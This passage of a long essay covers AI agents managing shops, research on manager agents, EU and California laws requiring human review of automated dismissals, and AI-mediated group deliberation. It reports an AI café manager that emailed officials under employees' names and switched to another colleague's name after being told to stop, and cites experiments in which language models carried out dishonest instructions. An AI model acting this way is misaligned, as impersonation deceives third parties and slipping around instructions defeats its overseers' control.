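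Mona's mistakes show how much a manager learns from being in the kitchen. It ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon's account of the "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas display such purchases to customers. These workers had more agency than London's ambulance crews did, because they could tell the coordinator it was wrong, get a reply, and make fun of it in public without losing their jobs.

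More seriously, Andon's staff discovered that Mona had sent emails to the alcohol licensing department under Andon employees' names, reasoning that officials would reply faster to a person. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, the lab told it to stop, but it then used another colleague's name. If one of those emails had contained a false statement about the café, it would have appeared to come from an employee who had never seen it. Andon's logs could have cleared that employee, but only after the licensing office had started asking questions. The lab could see what Mona was doing and correct it, but an instruction is weak oversight if the agent can forget it or apply it too narrowly. Removing Mona's ability to send emails in other people's names would be stronger oversight.

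### Managing as a mathematical problem

Anecdotes from two small shops can't show how well AI agents manage in general. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) proposes the "Manager Agent" as a measurable research problem. The agent receives a goal, breaks it into a task graph, assigns the tasks to human and AI workers, follows their progress, changes the plan when circumstances change and keeps the people who commissioned the work informed.

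They describe the problem as a partially observable stochastic game. It differs in two ways from the Markov decision process behind the planner in AtomicOrchid: the manager sees only part of the state, and the workers make choices of their own. At each moment the world is in some state $s$. Every participant $i$, manager or worker, gets a partial observation $o_i$ and picks an action $a_i$. The next state $s'$ then depends on what everybody did, with probability

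$$P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n),$$

and each participant receives a reward $R_i$, which may differ from everyone else's. The manager looks for the way of acting that gives it the highest expected total reward, given what the workers are likely to do.

The late arrival in July fits this description. Part of the state was whether the shop door was open. Luna received a message from the assistant promising to be half an hour late, and observed nothing after that. The assistant had some reason not to report the other 61 minutes. A good manager would have treated an hour of silence as information and checked the camera, but Luna in effect treated the message as the state of the shop.

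The manager's reward is also hard to write down, because it combines several aims whose importance shifts. Suppose a project has 20 tasks and the rules require a lawyer's approval for five of them, at two days each. If the approvals happen one after another, a manager that waits for all five adds ten days. One that skips them finishes sooner but breaks the rules, and one that drops the five tasks is fast and compliant but leaves the job unfinished. Masters and colleagues built a simulator, MA-Gym, and tested managers based on GPT-5 on 20 workflows. The managers struggled to complete the goal, respect the constraints and finish quickly at the same time.

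GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and newer models might do better. Simulated workers also don't eat the stock or resent a rota, so a good score in MA-Gym would not show how an agent handles real staff. MA-Gym does have the advantage that other researchers can rerun its 20 workflows with a different manager, whereas nobody can rerun Luna's first five months at Andon Market.

### Bad orders from software, and to it

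Luna's leniency does little harm beyond its own shop. An AI manager could do much more harm if it told its staff to do something wrong and they obeyed. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2024), in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, ran four experiments with 1,701 people in total. Participants followed unethical instructions less often when the supervisor was an AI than when it was a human, including in the last experiment, where real money was at stake. The first experiment suggests this was because people attributed less of a mind to the AI. The effect also varied with age and with how readily a person usually complies without arguing.

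This is mildly reassuring, and it fits the baristas' treatment of Mona. It is also consistent with the Minecraft experiment, in which people accepted lower pay from an AI manager, because a worker can accept poor treatment and still refuse to cheat somebody else. But a few minutes in an experiment are a poor guide to a year in a job, where a person who refuses the manager may lose shifts. The protection also depends on people knowing that the instruction comes from software, and the officials had no warning of this when Mona wrote under a colleague's name.

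Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied instructions in the other direction, from people to machines, in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, whose main task was to report the result of a die roll, with more pay for higher numbers. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine. About three-quarters of those who had to write an explicit rule, such as which number to report for each roll, were honest, compared with between 12% and 16% of those who only set a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

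The dial let people profit from a lie without stating one. Andon's instruction to Luna, "Make a profit", is a similar kind of goal. Andon did not want to cheat anyone, and its monitoring was designed to catch any cheating by Luna. But a less careful owner could give the same instruction, avoid asking how the agent achieved it, and later claim never to have ordered anything improper. The question about the "right fit" was somewhat similar, since a boss who asks it can get a dismissal without proposing one. Requiring bosses to write down their reasons for a dismissal before consulting the agent would make that harder.

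Köbis and colleagues then compared how human and machine agents responded to instructions in ordinary language. People did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people, but the language models were far more likely than the human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Warnings in the models' instructions reduced the cheating but usually did not eliminate it. The most effective warning was a blunt ban on cheating in that specific task. The models they tested are now well behind the best, so the exact rates may be different for newer models.

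Together, the two sets of experiments give firms a reason to keep people in junior posts even where agents could do the work. If Luna orders a human assistant to mislabel the candles, she may well refuse, and more readily than if the order came from a human boss. An AI assistant would be more likely to comply.

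## Laws that require a human behind a software manager

Andon Labs chose to have people review Luna's recommendation before dismissing the shop assistant. Laws in the European Union and California make such a review mandatory for some decisions. The laws differ in whom they protect, which decisions they cover, and what the reviewer must do beyond agreeing with the software.

### The Platform Work Directive

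The most detailed of these laws is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. It applies to a company that organises paid work by individuals, at a customer's request and at least partly online, and that uses automated systems to monitor those individuals or make decisions about them. The company can be based anywhere, as long as the work takes place in the EU.

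Once the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the Directive presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. But most of its rules on software management also protect the self-employed, so a driver can find out how the app scores her without first proving that she is an employee.

A platform may not use its automated systems to process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or to collect data while she is neither working nor offering to work. Foodinho's tracking of couriers outside working hours would break the rule on collecting data. A platform also may not predict whether a worker will join a union, or infer such things as her health, religion or migration status. It may not identify her by searching a database of faces or fingerprints, though the wording seems to allow checking a selfie against her own photograph.

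By a worker's first day, the platform must tell her in plain language which automated systems affect her. It must list the kinds of data they use, the main factors in their decisions and how much each one counts, and the grounds on which it may close an account or refuse payment. It must tell her again before making any change that affects her working conditions. Workers' representatives get a fuller version of this information. She can also take her ratings with her when she leaves, as Zittrain proposed for online workers in 2008.

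These duties cover systems that "take or support" decisions, so a platform can't avoid them by arguing, as Uber did in Amsterdam, that people made the final decision.

A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or to do something equally damaging. Software may still set fares and assign trips by itself. The rule can delay a platform's response to suspected fraud, because the platform can't suspend a driver automatically and have someone review the file afterwards.

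The platform must also employ enough people to oversee its systems. These people need the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. At least every two years, the platform must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how the systems' decisions affect workers. If it finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, it must take the steps needed to prevent a repetition, which may mean changing or shutting down the system.

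The requirements of competence and protection apply to the people who oversee and evaluate the systems, but the person who closes an account need only be "a human being". A platform could therefore employ a well-trained oversight team and leave dismissals to a junior employee with a backlog of cases. National laws could close this gap by requiring the same person to do both jobs, or at least by giving the people in both jobs the same protection.

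A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and discuss it with a named contact who has the authority to deal with it. If the platform suspends her account or refuses to pay her, it must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply with reasons within two weeks. Some self-employed people lose these rights because they count as "business users" under a separate EU regulation on online marketplaces.

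The deadline for correcting a decision can pass before the platform has to answer a worker's request for review. If a decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of "the adoption of the decision". Suppose it closes her account on 1 March and she asks for a review on the 10th. The platform has until the 24th to reply, but on a literal reading it should have corrected the mistake by the 15th. If it can't undo the decision, it owes her compensation. Data protection authorities can impose fines up to the GDPR maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

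### Four countries met the deadline

A directive sets goals that each member state must meet through its own laws, and the deadline for this one was 2 December 2026. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports that Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, and that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employee status. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the Directive, and that about ten other states had finished consulting or published plans. A few days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) counted eight governments, including Germany's, that had not published a draft.

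Estonia met the deadline but chose to do the minimum. Its draft, as dv.ee's *Платформы довольны* (2026) described it in July, required a person to take part in dismissals and account blocks. Bolt, the Estonian ride-hailing company, welcomed the draft because its drivers would remain independent. The same article wrongly states that the Directive no longer contains a presumption of employment. The negotiators dropped the EU-wide list of criteria for applying the presumption, but they kept the presumption itself in Article 5. If Estonia's final law leaves it out, the country met the deadline without doing what the Directive requires.

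Poland missed the deadline, but its draft bill is more demanding. Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) says the bill would let a courier ask the labour inspectorate to reclassify her instead of going to court, and would let inspectors start a case themselves. The bill would also extend the presumption to the intermediaries that some platforms use to hire people. Witzak, a researcher at Ruhr University Bochum, regards such intermediaries as perhaps the most serious threat to the rules, and argues in *A window of opportunity at risk* (2026) that legal duties should fall on whoever actually controls prices, access and performance targets, however many contractors are in between.

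The Directive relies on workers' representatives to help evaluate the software, but many German riders may have none. German employees usually deal with their employer's technology through a works council, an elected body with a say in how the employer monitors them. In January 2026, however, the Federal Labour Court ruled that a delivery area run purely through an app is not an "establishment" that can have its own council (Parekh and Bell, *EU Platform Work Directive*).

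The European Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice. Human Rights Watch notes that in 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million over delays with a directive on whistle-blowers. Human Rights Watch also suggests that some governments may be waiting, hoping the EU will weaken the rules, since employers' groups have already asked the Commission to rewrite parts of them.

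### What the AI Act adds

The Directive protects people who work through platforms, while the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 covers employers of every kind. The Act regulates AI systems more than the decisions made with them. It classes as high-risk any AI system intended for recruitment, for decisions on promotion or dismissal, for monitoring and evaluating workers, or for allocating tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits. The last category probably excludes a program that sends the nearest ambulance, but it includes an app that reserves good shifts for highly rated drivers.

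The Act divides the duties between two parties. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The provider must assess the risks, test the system for accuracy, make sure it keeps logs and write instructions for using it. It must also design the system so that a person can understand, disregard or reverse its output, and can stop the system. The design must help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine recommends.

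The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, here the employer. It must follow the instructions, watch for problems and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work. A worker seriously harmed by a decision can ask the deployer what part the AI played in it.

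Unlike the Directive, the Act does not reserve dismissals for people. Under the Act alone, an employer could let software decide whom to dismiss, provided that a competent person oversaw it. The high-risk duties for employment systems do not apply yet, because an amending law postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act's ban on AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025.

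### California's second attempt

California's legislature passed its first bill on software managers in September 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower bill, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. State senator Jerry McNerney wrote both. The table compares the vetoed bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), with the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

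| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before the employer uses the software | Required | Not required |
| Decisions that software may not make alone | Discipline, dismissal and closing an account | Discipline and dismissal |
| Human check when the employer relies mainly on software | Review the output and gather any other relevant information | Corroborate the decision from the software's own data or from other information |
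| If the check fails | No specific rule | The employer may not use the output |
| Customer ratings | Not as the only or main input | No specific limit |
| What workers can see | A copy of 12 months of their own data | A description of their own data |

Newsom shared McNerney's concern about unregulated software but considered the first bill too broad. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports three objections. The bill would have required notices even for "the most innocuous tools", its limit on customer ratings might have stopped employers from rewarding good staff, and new state privacy rules already covered part of the problem. McNerney removed the advance notices and the limit on ratings. The revised bill passed the Assembly 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10, according to the bill history on GovBuddy.

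Those cuts explain fairly well why Newsom signed the bill, but it also lost provisions he had not publicly objected to. The California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) shows that in June 2026 the bill still covered "deactivation", the closing of a gig worker's account. Successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) change "worker" to "employee" and remove deactivation, though the signed law still mentions it once, apparently by oversight, in a clause on the burden of proof. An earlier version had also let workers sue for damages themselves. The signed law, nicknamed the "No Robo Bosses Act", gives no clear protection to drivers whom an app classes as contractors, who are among the people most exposed to dismissal by software.

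The most important change may be that SB 947 lets the human reviewer use the data that produced the software's output, whereas SB 7 required the reviewer to look for information beyond that output. Suppose an employee delivers parcels late because the buildings are locked, as Stephen Normandin says happened to him. A reviewer who compares the software's score with the delivery log will find that the parcels were late, and may never hear about the locks. The Amsterdam court would probably not have accepted such a check, because it wanted to see what the reviewers had contributed. SB 947 is stronger than SB 7 in another respect, because it bars an employer from acting on an output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

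The human check and the written notice to the employee apply only if the employer relied "primarily" on software. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the law does not define the term, so a manager could claim that the score was just one of several things she considered. As a partial safeguard, once somebody shows that the employer used such software for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules.

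The penalty is $500 per violation, so a firm that unlawfully dismissed 100 people might pay $50,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation. That could be less than a reviewer's annual salary. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, which a large employer would have more reason to fear.

### A courier in Madrid and a barista in Stockholm

Suppose that in December 2026 an AI agent dismisses a courier who delivers meals for an app in Madrid, and no person looks at the decision. A week later, another agent dismisses a barista in a Stockholm café like the one Mona runs.

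The Directive was written for people like the courier, but Spain had not put it into national law by the deadline. Workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has done so, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The courier does have other protection. Parekh and Bell explain that Spanish law has presumed since 2021 that delivery riders are employees, and that any employer using algorithms in employment decisions has a duty of transparency. An agent that simply closed the courier's account would also have failed to meet two Spanish requirements for a disciplinary dismissal. The employer must give the grounds in writing and, under a Supreme Court ruling of November 2024, must let the worker respond before dismissing them.

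The Directive will not protect the barista, even after Sweden adopts it in full. Customers walk into the café and order at the counter, so the café is not a digital labour platform, no matter how much of its management is done by software. Sweden's ordinary employment law still applies. An employer needs objective grounds to dismiss a permanent employee, and must normally warn the employee, and her union if she has one, two weeks before giving notice for reasons that relate to her personally. These rules give her time to object, but their drafters assumed the employer would be a person or a company run by people.

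Both workers can also rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule that the drivers used against Uber. It has exceptions, such as when the automated decision is necessary for a contract, but an employer would struggle to show that it could not have asked a person to decide. Even under that exception, the worker has the right to reach a human, give her side and contest the result.

The employer is legally responsible for both dismissals. An AI agent has no legal personality, so it can't pay compensation or appear before a tribunal. In Stockholm the employer is the company that owns the café. In Madrid it is presumably the delivery company. If that company hired the courier through a subcontractor, the two may dispute which of them must pay, but the Directive would require Spain to give the courier the same protection as a courier hired directly.

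From December 2027, the AI Act could also hold a software firm accountable if it sold the delivery company its agent. As the provider, the firm would answer to regulators if the agent's design made it impossible to override. The delivery company, as deployer, would answer for failing to have someone who could override the agent. A café owner who built their own agent on another company's language model would probably be both provider and deployer.

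Once Spain acts, the courier will have a clear right, which the barista lacks, to have a human make any decision to dismiss him. It is hard to see a good reason for the difference, since losing a job to an unsupervised agent is no less serious for the barista than for the courier.

### Whether the human makes a difference

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, doubts that such rules achieve much. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone. Others require that officials be free to depart from the software's advice, or that their involvement be "meaningful".

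Green thinks that a ban on purely automated decisions is easy to evade, since an agency can add an official who approves everything. The other rules depend on people being able to tell good advice from bad, and he finds little support for this in the research. People often defer to software when it is wrong, and when they override it, they often make the decision worse. Explaining the software's reasoning does not reliably help, because an explanation can increase trust in bad advice as well as good.

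Green ran one of the experiments behind this view with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), they had online workers make predictions about criminal defendants and loan applicants with an algorithm's help. The participants could not judge the algorithm's accuracy and did not adjust how much they relied on it to match its performance. They were not trained officials and no real defendant's freedom was at stake, so professionals might do better.

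Green also argues that ineffective oversight does harm. It reassures the public that somebody is in control, so an agency can adopt a faulty system that it might otherwise have had to defend or abandon. When it fails, the agency and the firm that sold the system can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error, which makes that official a "moral crumple zone". Green would instead require agencies, before using an algorithm, to show that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval.

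The 41 policies show what governments have relied on. The evidence that people make poor overseers comes from other studies, many of which tested people who had little information beyond the algorithm's advice. Defenders of oversight can argue that reviewers do better when they have independent information, enough time and the power to reverse a decision.

A technical fault at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed a test of this reply. Staff there used a computer's risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and the fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Staff did not know about the fault, but they had the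 caller's account and the family's records. This is better evidence about real work than an online experiment, though it comes from one office and staff did not catch every error.

Reviewers also need time, which a company can realistically give them for the most serious decisions. In the earlier fraud detection example, software flagged 1,890 drivers, more than half of them honest. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take 630 hours, or about 16 weeks of one person's work. Two-minute reviews would take only 63 hours, but reviewers would not have time to phone a driver and ask about the detour.

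By this standard, the Directive answers Green better than SB 947 does. Its overseers have authority and protection from dismissal, and its regular evaluations cover the whole system instead of one case at a time. SB 947 lets a reviewer work from the software's own data and does not protect a reviewer who keeps disagreeing with the software. But neither law requires a company to publish how often its reviewers overrule the software. If reviewers had confirmed all 1,890 flags in the example, that figure alone would give a regulator good reason to investigate.

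## Software that turns a group's discussion into one answer

When five depot managers each estimate how long a road will stay closed, software can combine their estimates by taking the average or median. A discussion is harder to combine because the software must first work out what each person thinks and which points matter. Two recent designs attempt this with language models. Conversational swarm intelligence links many small conversations into a large one, and the Habermas Machine drafts a statement that the whole group might accept.

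Suppose thieves have taken several bicycles from a block of 25 flats, and one resident from each flat joins a discussion about padlocking the back gate at night. Rosa, one of the 25, uses a wheelchair and comes in by the gate because the front entrance has steps. She couldn't reach a padlock. A keypad mounted lower would keep thieves out and let her in, but it costs more.

### Linking small conversations

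Louis Rosenberg's company, Unanimous AI, sells a platform called Thinkscape for discussions too large for one chat room. The company based the method on schools of fish, in which each fish reacts only to its neighbours but a change of direction spreads through the whole school. Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023), in *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights*, describe an early version. For the residents, it would work like this:

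1. The software splits the 25 people at random into five text chats of five. Conversation works best with about four to seven people, and at around ten it tends to become a series of monologues.
2. An AI agent in each room reads the messages in batches. It picks out suggestions and the reasons for and against them, and estimates how strongly people hold their views.
3. The agent passes a summary to a neighbouring room, where another agent works it into the chat.
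4. A language model keeps rating each person's support for each option from −3 to +3, based on what they have written. Anyone who hasn't mentioned an option counts as 0. When time runs out, the option with the highest average wins.

Suppose the 20 people in the other four rooms each rate the padlock +1. Rosa rates it −3, and the other four people in her room give no rating, which counts as 0. The padlock averages 17/25, or 0.68. Rosa then suggests the keypad, and all five people in her room rate it +3. Nobody else has heard of it, so it averages 15/25, or 0.60, and the padlock wins. If an agent had carried the idea to one other room, and the five people there had rated it +1, the keypad would have averaged 0.80 and won.

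The agent's summary also needs to be specific. "One resident is worried about access" is a true summary of what Rosa wrote, but people in the other rooms can't act on it unless they also hear about the wheelchair and the keypad.

Unanimous AI has since changed how the software chooses which points to pass on. In the version it tested in 2025, a matching algorithm favors points that a room has not considered and that challenge its current view. A room set on the padlock would probably hear Rosa's objection. This protects minorities, but it also gives some arguments more exposure than they would get from their support alone. The residents could not easily tell which rule the software was using.

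### What the company's experiments found

Nearly all the evidence on conversational swarms comes from Unanimous AI itself, often with a co-author from Carnegie Mellon University. In the 2023 study, 81 Republican voters in 15 rooms had six minutes to predict which of six presidential candidates the American public would support most. They chose Ron DeSantis and produced 410 reasons for and against the candidates. Nobody can check their prediction, because the public never had to choose among those six.

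An IQ test does have right answers. For Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, groups of about 35 people solved visual puzzles in seven linked rooms, with up to four minutes for each puzzle. They got 80.5% right, while people who took the test alone averaged 45.7%, with a standard deviation of 18.6 points. The average person has an IQ of 100 and each standard deviation is worth 15 points, so the groups' IQ was

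$$100 + 15 \times \frac{80.5 - 45.7}{18.6} \approx 128.$$

A group can beat its average member by voting, so the researchers also simulated votes among people who had taken the test alone, which scored 64.1%. The researchers treat the remaining gap as evidence for their method, but the simulated voters had not talked to anyone. Five people who discuss a puzzle may correct each other's mistakes without an AI agent. A better test of the agents would compare groups in linked rooms with groups that talk among themselves but receive nothing from outside.

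Other early results were more modest or rested on little evidence. In one study, 245 people in a linked discussion estimated the number of gumballs in a jar with half the error of an ordinary survey, but the study used only one jar. In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024), groups of 25 to 30 people picked fantasy football players for 11 weeks and outperformed 66% of the people who filled in a survey.

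In the summer of 2025 the company tested its method on real forecasts. In *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in a Real-world Forecasting Task*, Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had linked groups of 20 to 25 fans predict the winners of 59 baseball games. A prediction counted as high-confidence if the group expected a winning margin of at least 1.5 runs. They emphasise that 78% of these high-confidence predictions were right, whereas betting odds implied 57%. The table converts these percentages into numbers of games.

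| | Games | Correct predictions | Correct predictions implied by the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 27 | 21 | about 15 |
| Low confidence | 32 | 13 | about 17 |
| All games | 59 | 34 | about 32 |

Over the whole set, the groups beat the odds by about two games. The researchers suggest that low-confidence predictions are a useful signal to bet the other way. They may be right, but luck could also produce one good half and one bad half, and it would take another season of predictions to tell.

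The company's best-controlled experiment tested a different kind of agent, one that searched the web and offered relevant facts without being asked. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) put fans in rooms of four or five and gave half the rooms an agent. Groups with the agent picked 76.4% of winners, compared with 60.0% for groups without it. The researchers moved the agents to the other rooms after every question, so a few knowledgeable fans are unlikely to explain the gain. The agent made no reliable difference when groups predicted the total number of runs.

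This is decent evidence that a well-informed agent can help, but not that linking rooms helps, because the agent supplied facts from the web. The rooms without an agent picked winners about as well as the linked groups of 2025, which got 58% right overall. The games and the fans were different, so the comparison is weak, but it doesn't suggest that linking achieved much.

An agent that supplies facts can also steer a group. One group in the 2026 experiment doubted San Francisco's pitching until the agent pointed out that the team's pitcher had done well lately. The group's preference for Boston weakened, though the group still picked Boston, which won. The agent could have looked up Boston's pitcher instead, and a true fact about him might have pushed the group toward Boston.

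The company's claims go further than these results. In a press release, Unanimous AI (2026) says that small linked teams can outperform hundreds of forecasters in a prediction market. Its list of announcements includes three US Air Force contracts from 2023 and 2024, but these don't show how well the method works.

### Drafting a statement the group can accept

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Its users never talk to one another. Suppose the residents leave the gate to a committee of five, including Rosa. Under the procedure in Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, the committee would go through these steps:

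1. Each member privately writes a paragraph with an opinion and reasons.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from the five paragraphs.
3. A smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings.
4. The software repeats this to produce several winning drafts. The members rank those themselves, and the same rule picks one.
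5. Each member privately criticises the chosen statement. The software uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the members rank these too.
6. The members say whether they prefer the original winner or the revised one.

The rule, known as the Schulze method, compares drafts two at a time. A draft that beats every other draft head to head wins. If the preferences run in a circle, the winner depends on the strength of the victories. The method suits software that may write several nearly identical drafts, because similar drafts do not split the vote. In a simple vote for favourites, the padlock would win with two votes if three members wanted a keypad but each preferred a different wording of it.

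Tessler and colleagues tested the system on more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. To compare it with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one person in each to write the group statements. These writers received some training and were promised a bonus. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. Outside raters also found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, though no better at including the minority's view. A professional mediator might have done better than these amateurs, but could not have written each statement in a few seconds, as the machine did.

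The criticism stage helped. In three larger sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. People might like a text more just because they worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everybody wrote criticisms but the software received them only some of the time. Members still preferred the statements that took their criticisms into account.

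The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured this by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Scores rose by about eight points on average, and in one set the share of unanimous groups went from 22.8% to 38.6%. When people only read and rated each other's opinions, the scores did not change. The effect may come from mediation in general, because opinions converged similarly in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

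Finally, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population used the system in three weekly sessions. The share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused these shifts, although their test could have missed a small slant. They were testing their own employer's system, just as Unanimous AI tested its own, but they registered their main analyses in advance and published their data, so outsiders can check the results.

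None of these people were deciding anything. The later paper *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as an open question whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

### Where Rosa's objection could disappear

The committee's result depends heavily on the drafts. If none of the 16 mentions the keypad, no voting rule can select it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the original system prevented exact repeats but did nothing else to ensure varied drafts. The predictions can also be wrong. A model may misread people who struggle to express their views or who don't write in standard English, and then cast votes on their behalf that they would not have cast themselves.

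Even when the drafts are good and the predictions are accurate, the choice of rule can determine which draft is selected. Suppose the model correctly predicts how much each member would agree with each of two drafts, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Padlock | Keypad |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the other four members | 8 | 7 |
| Rosa | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 32 | 36 |

The Habermas Machine uses only the rankings, so the padlock wins by four votes to one, even though the four barely care and Rosa couldn't get home. Adding up the scores would select the keypad, and so would a rule based only on the least satisfied member's score. An earlier version of the system used both kinds of rule. However, adding up scores assumes that one person's 8 means the same as another's, and it rewards exaggeration. If one of the four falsely rated the keypad 0, its total would drop to 29 and the padlock would win.

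Criticising the padlock statement gives Rosa another chance to influence the result, and the experiments suggest that criticism helps people in the minority. On average, 29% of a group was in the minority on a question. The first statements gave minority opinions the same weight, 29%, and the revised ones gave them 36%. An operator who skipped the criticism stage to save time would therefore get a text less favourable to dissenters. The time limit also matters on Thinkscape, because the option that is ahead when it expires wins, even if Rosa's idea is still spreading.

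The operator makes all these choices before anyone writes anything. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Palomo Hernández that the system's target, training data and aggregation rule each contain a view of what deliberation ought to achieve. The example of the gate supports her argument, because a reasonable rule can defeat Rosa without anyone tampering with the software.

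### Quiet members, and a text nobody wrote

At an ordinary residents' meeting, Rosa might not get to speak. The Habermas Machine gives every member the same time to write, keeps the opinions private and counts everyone's predicted ranking equally. Thinkscape also seems to help people who say little. Rosenberg and colleagues report that in an earlier test with groups of 48, people wrote 51% more than in an ordinary chat room, and the gap between the most and least talkative was 37% smaller. But writing more doesn't necessarily give people more influence, so the 36% weight is better evidence of influence because it measures what reached the final statement.

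It is less clear why members endorse the result. In one set of groups, people said in two-thirds of rounds that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph did. They may have learned something from the statement or been persuaded by a fluent text that left out the awkward parts, and the survey can't distinguish the two.

According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, another critic, Volpe, argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation, since he did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues had already considered in 2024 whether agreement is a desirable aim. They answered that a statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without sharing every view in it. This is a good answer if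 the statement records that one resident can't use a padlock, but not if it records only that residents "broadly support improved security".

A human secretary also writes sentences that no member wrote, but the members can ask her why she left something out. Users of the Habermas Machine never see one another's paragraphs, and they see only the few drafts the software picks for them to rank. Rosa's four colleagues could therefore approve a statement that omits her reason without knowing she gave one. They would have a fair excuse, but the group would still have excluded her. Only Rosa could notice the omission, so the safeguard depends on her having the energy to complain.

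Tessler and colleagues warn that aiming for endorsement in a very large group could produce short, bland statements, and that people would struggle to check a summary of 1,000 opinions for invented ones. Even with an AI mediator, people must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes reducing this work by letting AI representatives deliberate for them. A member could then endorse a text without having contributed even a paragraph to it.

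Software can also help people prepare for a discussion and leave the discussion to them. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned some of 1,173 Americans to think an issue through with a chatbot that did not push them towards a view. These participants then met in small groups, and their discussions scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a standard index of quality than those of people who had not reflected first. The gain over people who had reflected alone was nearly as large. These gains are modest, but the participants spoke for themselves and could ask each other what they meant.

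### Records that would let Rosa trace her objection

Unanimous AI's software stores every assertion and can generate what Rosenberg and colleagues call "forensic reports" on how a group reached its decision. A report that was only another summary would be of limited use to Rosa, since an earlier summary may have lost her point. She would need her original messages, the exact words each agent used to pass them on, a list of the rooms that received them, and the software's ratings of her views over time.

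On the committee, Rosa would need all the drafts, including the rejected ones, and both the rankings the model predicted for her and the rankings she actually gave. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting people see and correct their predicted rankings during the discussion, while a correction can still change the result. For a group of 1,000, they propose 100 tables of ten people, grouped into ten clusters of ten tables, with a statement at every level that anyone can inspect. Rosa could then see that her table's statement mentioned the wheelchair and her cluster's did not. The records should not reveal who wrote the other opinions, since people may have been frank only because they were writing in private.

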